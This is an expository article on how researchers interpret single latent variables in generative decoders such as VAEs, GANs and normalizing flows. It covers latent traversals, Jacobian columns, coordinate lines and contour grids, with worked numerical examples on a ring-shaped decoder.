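# Measuring what single latent variables control in a generative decoder

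## What are a decoder, a latent variable and a latent traversal?

A generative decoder is a function $g$, nearly always a neural network, that turns a list of numbers into a piece of data $x$, such as an image. The numbers $z_1, \dots, z_d$ are its latent variables, and together they form the latent vector $z$, so $x = g(z)$. "Latent" means hidden. The training set contains images but no values of $z$, so usually nobody decides beforehand what each variable should represent. To find out what a latent variable controls, researchers mostly change it, keep the others fixed and look at the output.

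Handwritten digits make a good small example. In MNIST, the standard collection, each image has 28 × 28 pixels, so $x$ is a list of 784 brightness values. Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, trained a decoder that draws such digits from just two latent variables. It has a single hidden layer:

$$g(z) = \operatorname{sigmoid}\big(W_2 \tanh(W_1 z + b_1) + b_2\big)$$

The weights $W_1, W_2$ and offsets $b_1, b_2$ come from training, and the sigmoid function squeezes each of the 784 results into the range from 0 to 1. (Strictly speaking each result is the probability that a pixel is white, and a printed picture shows the probabilities as shades of grey.)

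To generate a new digit, one draws $z$ at random from a fixed probability distribution called the prior. Kingma and Welling use a standard normal prior, so each latent variable is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. About 95% of each variable's values lie between −2 and 2, and a value of 5 practically never occurs.

### Three ways to obtain a decoder

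Different training procedures can produce the same kind of function $g$. Three types of model matter here, and they differ in whether one can recover the latent vector from an image.

| Model type | Encoder (image to $z$) | Invertible decoder | Dimensions of $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder (VAE) | Yes, approximate | No | Usually far fewer than $x$ |
| Generative adversarial network (GAN) | None in the basic form | No | Usually far fewer than $x$ |
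| Normalizing flow | Yes, exact | Yes | The same as $x$ |

A VAE, the type that Kingma and Welling introduced, trains the decoder together with an encoder, a second network that runs the other way. Given an image, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$ for each latent variable. Training draws $z_i = \mu_i + \sigma_i \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is standard normal noise, decodes the result, and adjusts both networks so as to raise

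$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $q(z|x)$ is the encoder's distribution and $p(z)$ is the prior. The expectation is high when the decoder reproduces the image well. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ penalizes encoder outputs that stray from the prior, and for normal distributions it equals $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \log \sigma_i^2)$. A latent variable adds nothing to this sum when $\mu_i = 0$ and $\sigma_i = 1$. If that holds for every image, the encoder has stored no information in the variable, so the decoder receives pure noise there and reproduces images best by ignoring it. A VAE can therefore easily contain latent variables that have no visible effect.

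The penalty applies to each image separately. Averaging the encoder's distributions over the whole training set gives the aggregate posterior, which describes where encoded data lie and may not match the prior. *Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) describes "dead zones" in latent space, regions that have probability under the prior but contain no encoded data. A decoder will still output an image for a point in a dead zone, but training has done little to constrain what that image looks like.

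A GAN has no reconstruction step. In the original GAN, described in *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014), the decoder is called the generator and trains against a discriminator, a network that outputs the probability that an image came from the training set. The discriminator is trained to tell real images from generated ones, and the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator mistakes for real ones. Finding the latent vector of a given photograph takes an extra network, which Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training afterwards. That vector may not be unique, because several latent vectors can produce the same image. In a failure they called "the Helvetica scenario", the generator maps so many values of $z$ to the same image $x$ that its output loses variety.

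A normalizing flow has a decoder that one can run backwards exactly. Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, give the defining requirement: the map must be invertible, and differentiable in both directions. This forces $z$ to have as many dimensions as $x$, so a flow for MNIST has 784 latent variables where Kingma and Welling's VAE had two. In return the density of any image has an exact formula,

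$$p(x) = p(z)\,|\det J(z)|^{-1}$$

where $J(z)$ is the matrix of all partial derivatives of $g$ and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which $g$ stretches volume near $z$. Training simply raises this density on the training images. Tabak and Vanden-Eijnden had defined the framework by 2010, according to the survey *Normalizing Flows* (2019), though it became popular only around 2015.

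It is hard to make a network both flexible and invertible. *Density estimation using Real NVP* (Dinh, Sohl-Dickstein and Bengio, 2016) does this by splitting the input into two parts, $a$ and $b$. It leaves $a$ unchanged and replaces $b$ with $b \cdot \exp(s(a)) + t(a)$, where $s$ and $t$ are neural networks of any complexity. Because $a$ is unchanged, the step can be undone by subtracting $t(a)$ and then multiplying by $\exp(-s(a))$. Each further layer changes the part that the previous layer left unchanged. Papamakarios and colleagues consider "latent variable" a poor name for the inputs of a flow, since an observed $x$ determines $z$ uniquely and nothing remains hidden, but the name is still used.

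### The β-VAE's heavier penalty

None of these training objectives asks that a single latent variable should mean anything. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues (2017), in *β-VAE*, tried to encourage it by multiplying the VAE's penalty by a number $\beta$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{q(z|x)}[\log p(x|z)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z|x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

With $\beta = 1$ this is the ordinary VAE. With $\beta > 1$, the model incurs a larger penalty for storing information about the image, which *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE* (2018) describes as constricting the effective encoding capacity of the latent bottleneck. The prior's coordinates are independent, so if the images also arise from independent factors, such as position and size, a code with a low penalty should give each factor its own latent variable. Higgins and colleagues proposed this hypothesis and supported it with experiments.

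The right weight $\beta$ varies widely between datasets. The reported values are 4 for simple two-dimensional shapes, 5 for rendered chairs, 20 for rendered faces and 250 for photographs of celebrities. A high $\beta$ blurs the images and may make the model drop factors that alter only a few pixels. If $\beta$ is too high, separation also gets worse, because the bottleneck is too narrow for all the factors and the model encodes several of them in one latent variable.

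### The latent traversal and its early history

A latent traversal starts from a base point, a latent vector that fixes every latent variable except the one under study, $z_i$. One then sets $z_i to a series of values, such as −3, −2, …, 3, and decodes each resulting vector. Papers usually print the outputs as a row of pictures. If $z_i$ moved continuously, the outputs would trace a curve in data space.

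Two related techniques produce images that look much like latent traversals. Goodfellow and colleagues showed rows in which a 1 becomes a 5 and a 7 becomes a 1, but they interpolated in a straight line between two latent vectors, which generally changes every latent variable at once. White moved faces along a "smile vector", the average latent vector of smiling faces minus that of unsmiling ones, which also combines many latent variables. Smooth, meaningful changes along such directions are evidence about the latent space, but they don't show what any single $z_i$ does.

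The earliest pictures of this kind for VAEs are two maps in an appendix to Kingma and Welling's 2013 paper, one of digits and one of faces, both from models with two latent variables. Kingma and Welling laid an evenly spaced grid over the unit square and passed each coordinate through the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function, so that 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95 become about −1.64, 0 and 1.64. The decoded points are therefore closest together where the prior has most of its probability. Every row and column of the map is a latent traversal, and with only two latent variables the map covers nearly everything the decoder can draw. A grid in 32 dimensions would be too large to print, so later papers show one row per latent variable, each from a few chosen base points.

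Kulkarni, Whitney and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Convolutional Inverse Graphics Network*, did this for faces. Their VAE-like model had 200 latent variables, and they moved one from −15 to 15 while holding the other 199 fixed. Moving one latent variable tilted the face up and down, and moving another turned it sideways. The traversal checked that these variables had learned the roles assigned to them before training. To teach the model these roles, they trained it on batches of images in which only one property of the scene varied. They replaced every latent variable except the one assigned to that property with its batch average, so the assigned variable had to account for the variation.

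Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016) trained *InfoGAN* without labels or sorted batches. They divided the input of a GAN into ordinary noise and a few latent variables called codes, and added a term to the objective that rewards images from which an auxiliary network can recover the codes. On MNIST they used one code with ten discrete values and two continuous codes drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. They could tell what the codes had come to mean only by looking at traversals: the discrete code largely selected the digit, and the continuous codes governed rotation and width. As a control, they varied the discrete code in an ordinary GAN and saw no clear meaning in the result. They ran the continuous traversals from −2 to 2, twice the range used in training, and the digits were still recognizable.

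Chen and colleagues' stated test was whether varying one latent variable produces only one type of meaningful change. When they varied the rotation and width codes, the generator also adjusted details such as stroke thickness, which they took as a sign of quality because the digits stayed natural-looking. Whether the rotation code passes their test depends on whether a thicker stroke counts as part of rotating a digit or as a second change, which we cannot determine from a row of pictures.

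In 2017, with the β-VAE, side-by-side traversals became the usual evidence that a representation is disentangled. Higgins and colleagues called a representation disentangled if single latent variables are sensitive to changes in single generative factors and relatively insensitive to changes in the others. For the VAE-based models, they encoded a real image to get the base point, then moved one latent variable from −3 to 3. On celebrity photographs, the latent variable that turned the head in the plain VAE also changed emotion, glasses and gender, while the β-VAE had one that turned the head with less change to other features. Their definition concerns how latent variables respond to changes in the image, whereas a traversal shows how the image responds to a change in a latent variable. The two can disagree if the encoder only approximately inverts the decoder.

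The practice is also somewhat circular. Where no labels exist, Higgins and colleagues recommended choosing $\beta$ by inspecting traversals, so a traversal from the chosen model partly reflects how the model was selected. They reported that on their dataset of two-dimensional shapes, the value chosen by eye closely matched the one chosen by a score computed from known factors. This supports choosing by eye for those shapes, but the same check isn't possible for photographs of faces, which have no list of known factors.

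### The Jacobian column

A traversal takes large steps. Its small-step version is easier to reason about. Take the base point $z$, add a small number $h$ to the $i$-th latent variable only, decode both points, and divide the difference by $h$:

$$J_i(z) \approx \frac{g(z + h e_i) - g(z)}{h}$$

where $e_i$ is the vector with 1 in place $i$ and 0 elsewhere. As $h$ shrinks, this becomes the exact derivative of the output with respect to $z_i$. It is the $i$-th column of the matrix $J(z)$ from the flow formula, hence the name Jacobian column. For the digit decoder it has 784 entries, one per pixel, and one can display it as an image in its own right: positive where the pixel brightens as $z_i$ grows, negative where it darkens.

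If the decoder were linear, $g(z) = Wz + b$, then $J_i$ would be the $i$-th column of $W$ at every base point. Moving $z_i$ would add the same picture to every image, and one traversal would tell the whole story. For Kingma and Welling's digit decoder, the rate of change of pixel $p$, whose current value is $y_p$, is instead

$$y_p(1-y_p)\sum_k (W_2)_{pk}\,(1-\tanh^2 a_k)\,(W_1)_{ki}, \qquad a = W_1 z + b_1$$

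The factor $1 - \tanh^2 a_k$ is close to 1 when the input $a_k$ to hidden unit $k$ is near zero, and close to 0 when the input is large in magnitude. Since $a_k$ depends on all the latent variables, changing $z_2$ can change how strongly the hidden units respond to $z_1$. The effect of $z_1$ on the image therefore depends on the value of $z_2$.

We can also compare two latent variables by their Jacobian columns. Two columns are orthogonal when their dot product, the sum over pixels of $J_i$ times $J_j$, is zero. Suppose an image has three pixels and $J_1 = (0.3, 0.3, 0)$. The column $(0, 0, 0.5)$ is orthogonal to $J_1$ because it affects a different pixel. The column $(0.2, -0.2, 0)$ affects the same two pixels as $J_1$, but it is also orthogonal because the products cancel ($0.06 - 0.06 = 0$). The column $(0.2, 0.1, 0)$ has a dot product of $0.09$ with $J_1$ and the angle between them is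 about 18 degrees, so the two latent variables do nearly the same thing at that point in latent space. Latent variables with orthogonal columns can therefore affect the same region of the image, as long as neither small change contains any amount of the other.

Galperin and Köthe (2025), in *Analyzing Generative Models by Manifold Entropic Metrics*, build their measures from these columns and argue that any unsupervised measure of what a latent variable does must use the decoder. A score computed from the encoder describes how latent values arise from images, so it does not measure the effect of changing a latent value on the image.

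### What follows from seeing the output change?

If the object in the picture turns when someone changes $z_5$, then at this base point and over this range, the decoder's output depends on $z_5$, and the change looks like rotation. This doesn't show that $z_5$ is the rotation variable, though people commonly conclude that it is. In Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE for two-dimensional shapes, both $z_5$ and $z_7$ rotated the object. The pair seemed to encode the cosine and sine of the angle, so neither was the rotation variable alone, and a row of pictures for $z_5$ would not reveal the role of $z_7$. From another base point, $z_5$ might have a different effect, and another training run might distribute the effects differently among the latent variables. How much can one infer about $z_i$ from seeing the output change, and what would one have to measure to infer more?

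## What shape does a latent variable trace in data space?

The outputs of a latent traversal are points on a curve. To say exactly which curve, choose the latent variables that may move and write $S$ for the set of their indices. The others, $z_{\text{rest}}$, keep their values from the base point. The latent manifold of $S$ is the set of all outputs that the decoder can still produce:

$$\mathcal{M}_S(z_{\text{rest}}) = \{\, g([z_S, z_{\text{rest}}]) : z_S \in \mathbb{R}^{|S|} \,\}$$

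Galperin and Köthe gave this definition in their 2025 paper. The number of moving variables is $|S|$. One moving variable traces a curve, called its coordinate line, and two trace a surface. If every latent variable moves, the latent manifold contains every output the decoder can produce, which for a normalizing flow is the whole data space.

This object has several names. *Principal Manifold Flows* (Cunningham, Cobb and Jha, 2022) calls it a contour, whether one latent variable moves or several. (It also uses $f$ for the decoder and $g$ for its inverse, the reverse of the notation here.) The word makes most sense for an invertible decoder with two latent variables. As $z_1$ moves, $z_2$ stays constant, so the curve is a contour of $z_2$, just as a line on a hiking map is a contour of height. The term "coordinate line", for a single moving variable, comes from geometry, where the meridians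 and circles of latitude on a globe are coordinate lines. *From Core to Detail* (Galperin and Köthe, 2026) adopts the term for decoders.

### When a surface collapses to a curve

The Jacobian columns $J_i$ with $i$ in $S$ span the latent manifold's tangent space, the flat space that touches the manifold at one point and extends in the same directions there. This space has $|S|$ dimensions if the columns are linearly independent, meaning that no column is a linear combination of the others.

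In the earlier example of an image with three pixels, the columns $(0.3, 0.3, 0)$ and $(0.2, 0.1, 0)$ are nearly parallel, but they still span a plane. If the second column were $(0.6, 0.6, 0)$, both latent variables would change the image in the same direction, and the tangent space would be a line. If that happens throughout a region, the supposed surface is a curve there. If it happens only at an isolated point, the surface may just have a pinch or a fold.

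A column can also be zero. When a VAE's decoder ignores a latent variable, the coordinate line of that variable is a single point.

Cunningham and colleagues constructed a dataset in which this depends on the other latent variable. Its points are

$$x = \big(z_1,\; z_2 \max(0,\, 1 - 1/|z_1|),\; \sin z_1\big)$$

At $z_1 = 4$, moving $z_2$ from −3 to 3 traces a straight segment of length 4.5. At $z_1 = 2$ the segment has length 3, and at $z_1 = 0.5$ it is a single point, because the maximum is zero whenever $|z_1| < 1$. The data therefore form a curve near the origin and a surface elsewhere.

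A flow cannot reproduce this collapse exactly, because its decoder has a differentiable inverse, which forces the Jacobian columns to be linearly independent everywhere. Cunningham and colleagues added a little noise to the training data to give it full dimension, then counted only the latent variables whose columns were longer than a small threshold. For a flow, the dimension of the data near a point therefore depends on the threshold.

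### One latent variable, many curves

A latent variable $z_i$ has one coordinate line for each setting of the other latent variables. Galperin and Köthe point out that "the latent manifold of $S$" usually means this infinite collection, because a nonlinear decoder does not treat its inputs independently. With ten latent variables, $z_1$ has $7^9$, or about 40 million, coordinate lines even if each of the other nine is limited to seven values, and a row of pictures shows only one of these lines.

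In a flow, two different coordinate lines of the same latent variable never meet, because a shared point would come from two different latent vectors, which invertibility rules out. Each data point therefore lies on exactly one coordinate line of $z_1$, one of $z_2$, and so on.

VAEs and GANs offer no such guarantee. In Kingma and Welling's digit decoder, the coordinate lines of $z_1$ even converge at both ends. As $z_1$ grows without limit while $z_2$ stays fixed, $z_1$ dominates the input to each hidden unit, and each $\tanh$ approaches 1 or −1 according to the sign of that unit's weight on $z_1$ (assuming none of those weights is exactly zero). The output therefore approaches the same image for every $z_2$. The same happens in the other direction, with a different image. Between these two images the lines spread out, like meridians between the poles. How soon they converge depends on the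 weights.

Some published traversals don't follow a single coordinate line. To trace, for example, the latent variable with the fifth-largest effect on handwritten digits, Cunningham and colleagues took 500 steps. At each step they recomputed the Jacobian, ranked the latent variables by the length of their columns, and moved the fifth-ranked one by 0.02. The ranking can change along the way, so the path may switch from one latent variable to another. The resulting pictures therefore show the fifth-largest effect at each step, which isn't necessarily the effect of a fixed variable such as $z_5$.

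### A ring with two latent variables

Galperin and Köthe tested their measures on synthetic data made from ten pairs of an angle and a radius. The first pair alone, with its constants rounded, gives a decoder that one can work out by hand:

$$g(z) = \big((1 + 0.05 z_2)\cos(0.44 z_1),\; (1 + 0.05 z_2)\sin(0.44 z_1)\big)$$

The output is a point in the plane. The first latent variable sets its angle, in radians, and the second sets its distance from the centre. These are the two traversals from the base point $z = (0, 0)$:

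| Value of the moving variable | Output when $z_1$ moves | Output when $z_2$ moves |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | (0.25, −0.97) | (0.85, 0) |
| −2 | (0.64, −0.77) | (0.90, 0) |
| −1 | (0.90, −0.43) | (0.95, 0) |
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 1 | (0.90, 0.43) | (1.05, 0) |
| 2 | (0.64, 0.77) | (1.10, 0) |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.97) | (1.15, 0) |

Moving $z_1$ traces an arc of radius 1 that reaches about 76 degrees to either side. Moving $z_2$ traces a straight segment from radius 0.85 to radius 1.15. The arc has length 2.64 and the segment 0.30.

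By the definition above, the coordinate line of $z_1$ is the full circle, since $z_1$ may take any value. But closing the circle requires values of $z_1$ from about −7.1 to 7.1, and a standard normal variable almost never gets that far from zero. Samples from this decoder therefore fill a curved band and leave the far side of the ring empty. A coordinate line can be much longer than the part that samples cover.

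The curve depends on the base point. The arc has radius 1.15 when $z_2 = 3$ and 0.85 when $z_2 = -3$. When $z_1 = 3$, the segment still points away from the centre but is almost vertical. From the traversal in the table alone, $z_2$ might appear to control horizontal position, while from $z_1 = 3$ it appears to control vertical position. Both traversals fit the description "distance from the centre", but finding that description takes more than one traversal.

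Differentiating the decoder gives the two Jacobian columns:

$$J_1 = 0.44\,(1 + 0.05 z_2)\begin{pmatrix} -\sin(0.44 z_1) \\ \cos(0.44 z_1) \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_2 = 0.05 \begin{pmatrix} \cos(0.44 z_1) \\ \sin(0.44 z_1) \end{pmatrix}$$

Their dot product is

$$0.44 \cdot 0.05\,(1 + 0.05 z_2)\,\big(-\sin(0.44 z_1)\cos(0.44 z_1) + \cos(0.44 z_1)\sin(0.44 z_1)\big) = 0$$

The two terms cancel for every $z$, so the arcs and the segments cross at right angles everywhere. The right angles depend on the choice of latent axes, and rotating the latent vector before decoding would generally remove them.

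The length of a column is the distance the output moves per unit change in the latent variable, and manifold entropy uses these lengths. $J_2$ always has length 0.05. $J_1$ has length 0.37 on the inner arc ($z_2 = -3$), 0.44 on the middle arc and 0.51 on the outer arc ($z_2 = 3$), because the same change of angle moves the output farther when the arc is farther from the centre.

### Straight lines and curved ones

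For comparison, consider the linear decoder that agrees with the ring at $z = (0, 0)$ and has the same Jacobian columns there:

$$g(z) = (1 + 0.05 z_2,\; 0.44 z_1)$$

Here $z_1$ traces a vertical line, and changing $z_2$ only shifts that line sideways. In any linear decoder, the Jacobian columns are the same at every base point, so each latent variable's coordinate lines are straight and parallel.

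The linear decoder approximates the ring well only near the base point. At $z_1 = 3$ it gives $(1, 1.32)$, while the ring gives $(0.25, 0.97)$. The two points are 0.83 apart, nearly three times the length of the whole $z_2$ traversal. We therefore learn little about the far end of a curved traversal from a Jacobian column measured at one point.

A decoder with straight coordinate lines can still be nonlinear. The segments of the ring, for example, are straight but point in different directions. Galperin and Köthe (2026) illustrate other possibilities with two more decoders that have two latent variables.

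In the first, $x = (e^{z_1 + z_2}, e^{-z_1 + z_2})$, the coordinate lines of $z_2$ are straight rays from the origin and those of $z_1$ are hyperbolas. They cross at 90 degrees at $z_1 = 0$, where the two latent variables have clearly separate effects. At $z_1 = 1$ they cross at only about 15 degrees, so the two variables have nearly the same effect.

The second decoder is $x = \big((z_1^2 - z_2^2)/2,\; z_1 z_2\big)$, and its coordinate lines are mostly parabolas. At $z_2 = 1$, $z_1$ traces a parabola that opens to the right. At $z_2 = 0$, the parabola collapses onto the horizontal axis. As $z_1$ goes from −3 to 3, the output moves from $(4.5, 0)$ to the origin and back, so $z_1 = -2$ and $z_1 = 2$ give the same point. Both Jacobian columns are zero at the origin, where the path turns back. A traversal like this would look as if the latent variable had reversed direction halfway, although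 $z_1$ increased at a steady rate.

Learned decoders can have both straight and curved coordinate lines. Galperin and Köthe trained flows on small photographs of faces, adding random noise to the pixels and penalizing Jacobian columns that were not orthogonal. The latent variables that carried only noise tended to have straight coordinate lines, much like $z_2$ on the ring. A heavier penalty also made the whole grid straighter. They argue that this happens because any linear decoder can be made orthogonal by rotating its latent space, whereas curved coordinates with right angles everywhere are a restrictive class. The penalty thus favours straight lines even where curved ones might fit the data better.

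### Drawing a contour grid

A contour grid shows many coordinate lines at once. The procedure is short:

1. Pick two latent variables, $z_i$ and $z_j$, and fix all the others at the base point.
2. Choose a list of values for each, for example −3, −2, …, 3.
3. Decode every combination, which in this case means 7 × 7 = 49 latent vectors.
4. Connect the outputs that share a value of $z_j$, in order of increasing $z_i$. These are the coordinate lines of $z_i$. Then do the same with the roles exchanged.

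The drawing in step 4 can mislead if the points are far apart. On the ring, neighbouring values of $z_1$ are 25 degrees apart, and a straight line between two such points passes 0.024 inside the true arc at its midpoint. Neighbouring arcs are only 0.05 apart, so the drawing is off by about half a cell. Keeping seven lines in each direction but decoding points along each in steps of 0.1 reduces the error to about 0.0002, though it requires 854 decoded points instead of 49.

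The grid covers one surface. If the decoder has more than two latent variables, a different base point gives a different surface and possibly a very different grid. The grid is also hard to draw when the output has more than three dimensions, because projecting it onto a page can make lines that never meet in data space appear to cross.

In two dimensions, a grid can show differences between models that random samples don't. Galperin and Köthe used "two moons", a standard set of points that form two interlocking crescents, to train three flows that differed only in their training objectives. All three fitted the data equally well, so plots of their random samples would look much the same. But in one flow, the lines of the first latent variable ran along both crescents and the lines of the second ran across them. In another, the first variable followed the lower crescent and the second followed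 the upper one. The third had a tangled grid with no such pattern.

### Equal steps or equal probabilities?

The main alternative to spacing the values in step 2 equally is to space them by probability, as Kingma and Welling did for their maps. For seven values, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function maps the probabilities 1/8, 2/8, …, 7/8 to −1.15, −0.67, −0.32, 0, 0.32, 0.67 and 1.15, so the prior puts one eighth of its probability between each pair of neighbours.

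Mehta, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *A high-bias, low-variance introduction to Machine Learning for physicists*, decoded two 5 × 5 grids of digits from a VAE with two latent variables, one spaced by equal steps and the other by equal probabilities under the prior. The digits were extremely similar over much of the equal-step grid and far more varied in the equal-probability grid. Mehta and colleagues attribute this to the prior, which equal steps don't take into account. If coordinate lines converge far from the centre, as they do in Kingma and Welling's decoder, that would add to the effect, since points there decode to nearly the same image.

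Spacing the grid by equal probabilities leaves out the extremes, though. The seven-value grid stops at ±1.15, and about 44% of samples have at least one of the two latent variables outside that range. A grid from −3 to 3 misses only about 0.5% of samples, and only this wider grid would show an unusual effect at a latent value of 2.5.

The spacing also changes what the size of a cell means. With equal steps, the sides of a cell are roughly proportional to the lengths of the two Jacobian columns. Cells are small where the output responds weakly to the latent variables, and long and thin where one variable has much more effect than the other. A cell's size does not indicate how many samples land in it. On the ring, the cell with $z_1$ between 0 and 1 has the same size and shape as the one on the same band with $z_1$ between 2 and 3, but it receives 16 times as many samples.

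When the seven grid values are spaced at equal probabilities, each cell receives 1/64 of the samples, so samples are denser where cells are smaller. The segments of the ring sit at 0, 8, 17 and 29 degrees to either side, closest together in the middle, where most samples fall. The decoder is unchanged and still moves the output by the same distance for each unit of $z_1$.

Very stretched cells can therefore point to a gap in the data. The Gaussian prior of a flow is one connected cloud, so if the data form separate clusters, some latent vectors must decode to points between them. The flow can keep those points rare only by stretching space strongly there. Galperin and Köthe name this as a limitation of their method for data with distinct classes, such as digits. When a traversal crosses such a gap, the decoded output changes abruptly, and this change reflects the gap as much as the role of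 the latent variable.

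## How is a traversal made for images and other large data?

A contour grid fits on a page only if the data have two or three dimensions. With more, one has to plot two data dimensions at a time, and the number of plots grows quickly. Galperin and Köthe's synthetic data, made from ten angles and ten radii, have 20 dimensions and 20 latent variables. That gives 190 pairs of data dimensions and 190 pairs of latent variables, so they counted 36,100 grids in a complete set, and drew a few of them. An MNIST digit has 306,936 pairs of pixels, and a plot of one pixel's brightness against another's would show very little about the digit anyway.

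For images there is a way out, because one small picture displays all 784 numbers at once. Researchers therefore give up drawing the curve and print points along it:

1. Choose a base point.
2. Choose a list of values, for example −3, −2, …, 3.
3. Replace the base point's $z_1$ with each value in turn, decode, and print the outputs side by side.
4. Restore $z_1$ and do the same for the other latent variables, one row each.
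5. Decide which rows to print, and in what order.

Rows of pictures don't show how far each step moves the output. On the ring, one step of $z_1$ moves the output by 0.44 and one step of $z_2$ moves it by only 0.05. This difference is obvious in a contour grid, but in rows of pictures, neighbouring tiles are the same distance apart on the page for both variables.

### Base point, range and number of steps

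The most common base point is the prior mean, where every latent variable is zero. It requires no encoder and is the same for every model with a standard normal prior. But with many latent variables, it is far from a typical sample. Galperin and Köthe trained flows with 2,352 latent variables on small colour photographs of faces. A random latent vector in these models has a length of about 48, while the prior mean has length zero. Many of the variables carry only noise. Setting them to zero removes it, so a face decoded near the prior mean looks cleaner than a random sample from the same model.

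The alternative is to encode a real image and start from its latent vector, as Higgins and colleagues did. The row then shows changes to one particular face. If the encoder gives $z_i = 0.6$ and the row uses whole numbers, the original face doesn't appear in the row. Adding −3, −2, …, 3 to the encoded value puts the original face in the middle, but the values then run from −2.4 to 3.6.

Whether a traversal shows any change can depend on the base point. For example, Cunningham and colleagues use synthetic data that are partly a curve and partly a surface. Traversing $z_2$ from the prior mean would give seven identical outputs, while traversing it from a base point with $z_1 = 4$ would give seven different ones.

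The range matters too. For $z_1$ on the ring, with $z_2 = 0$, the three common choices give:

| Range of $z_1$ | Samples outside the range | Length of the arc | Distance between its ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 2 | 4.6% | 1.76 | 1.54 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.27% | 2.64 | 1.94 |
| −4 to 4 | 0.006% | 3.52 | 1.96 |

Varying a latent variable over a wide range makes weak effects easier to see, but the images at the ends of the range come from values that the model almost never samples, and they may look unlike any training image. The range can instead run from the smallest to the largest value that the encoder produces on real data. This suits VAEs, whose encoded values needn't follow the prior, though a single unusual image can determine an end of the range.

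Too few steps can hide a change. Suppose a latent variable turns a square by 90 degrees per unit. In steps of 1, every tile shows the same upright square, and the variable appears to do nothing. Steps of 0.25 would reveal the rotation.

### Constant rows and missing rows

If the decoder ignores $z_i$, changing it has no effect, so every picture in the row is the same. VAEs often have such rows. The best VAE that Galperin and Köthe trained on faces was a FactorVAE, which adds a penalty on statistical dependence between latent variables. It used only 20 of its 32 latent variables, so 12 of its rows would be constant.

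Designers often provide more latent variables than they expect to need. Vemishetty and Arora (2025), in *Towards Evaluating Robustness of Prompt Adherence in Text to Image Models*, trained VAEs with 8 or 10 latent variables on images of a single shape with four varying properties: its kind, its size and its two position coordinates. They considered a purely disentangled latent space highly unlikely. With that many spare variables, some rows of a traversal are likely to be constant or to repeat a change visible in another row.

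A flow can't have an exactly constant row, since its Jacobian columns are never zero, but it can have rows that look constant. In the face flow with the orthogonality penalty, the least important latent variables have columns about 0.05 long, the same size as the noise added to each colour value during training. Moving such a variable from −4 to 4 changes the image as a whole by about 0.4. The image has 2,352 colour values, so each typically changes by less than 0.01, which is too little to notice.

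The numbering of latent variables is usually arbitrary, so it helps to sort the rows by the size of their effect. Galperin and Köthe sort by manifold entropy, which is larger when the Jacobian columns are longer. Their main figure shows hand-picked examples, and an appendix shows the 100 leading latent variables from another training run with the same settings. The appendix is better evidence about the model as a whole because nobody filtered out the dull or confusing cases, though it covers only 4% of the latent variables.

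### How much of the latent space do the rows cover?

With 10 latent variables and 7 values each, a full grid has $7^{10} = 282{,}475{,}249$ points. Traversals from one base point show at most 70 of the corresponding images, about one in four million. If the base point is the prior mean and zero is among the seven values, the same image appears in all ten rows, so only 61 of the 70 are distinct. Galperin and Köthe likewise object that the usual method, though easy to interpret, probes just one slice of the latent space with each set of rows.

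How much this matters depends on the decoder. Suppose the effects of the latent variables simply add up:

$$g(z) = g(0) + \sum_i \big(g(z_i e_i) - g(0)\big)$$

The 61 pictures would then determine all 282 million. If the latent variables interact, the rows can be badly misleading, and we can't tell from the rows alone whether they interact.

One extra decoding can reveal an interaction between two variables. On the ring, moving only $z_1$ to 3 gives $(0.25, 0.97)$, and moving only $z_2$ to 3 gives $(1.15, 0)$. If the effects added up, moving both would give $(0.40, 0.97)$. The decoder gives $(0.29, 1.11)$, which is 0.18 away. That error is larger than the 0.15 by which $z_2$ alone moves the output, because moving $z_1$ turns the direction in which $z_2$ acts by 76 degrees.

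A two-variable image grid repeats this check at several values of $z_j$. $z_i$ varies across the page and $z_j$ varies down it, so each row is a traversal of $z_i$ at a different value of $z_j$. If changing $z_i$ turns a face to the left in the top row but widens it in the bottom row, the effect of $z_i$ depends on $z_j$. Ten latent variables form 45 pairs, so making a 49-picture grid for every pair takes 2,205 pictures. Each grid holds the other eight variables at the base point, so the grids would not show an interaction that appears only when three variables change together.

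The second axis can be a class label instead of a latent variable. Galperin and Köthe trained a flow on handwritten digits, with the digit's label as an additional input. For each of the 20 most important latent variables, they decoded the values −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 once for every digit from 0 to 9. This produced 1,000 pictures for 20 of the 784 latent variables. A viewer can use them to check whether a variable that thickens a 3 also thickens a 7.

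### The difference between the two ends

To save space, one can keep only the ends of a row. Galperin and Köthe decode $z_i = 4$ and $z_i = -4$ with all other latent variables at zero, and subtract one image from the other. They call the two images and their difference the archetype of the latent variable. The difference has a simple relation to the Jacobian column:

$$g(4e_i) - g(-4e_i) = \int_{-4}^{4} J_i(t e_i)\,dt$$

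The difference image adds up all the small changes along the line, weighting each part of the range equally. Half of the range lies beyond ±2, where fewer than 5% of samples fall, so much of the difference image may come from values that are rare in practice.

Changes in opposite directions cancel in this sum. The table above shows a mild case, where widening the range from ±3 to ±4 lengthens the arc by 0.88 but moves its ends only 0.02 further apart. If $z_1$ moved the output all the way round the ring, the ends would meet and the difference would be zero. In the decoder $x = \big((z_1^2 - z_2^2)/2,\; z_1 z_2\big)$ from the previous section, with $z_2 = 0$, both $z_1 = 4$ and $z_1 = -4$ give $(8, 0)$. The difference image would be blank even though $z_1$ moves the output 8 units to the origin and 8 units back.

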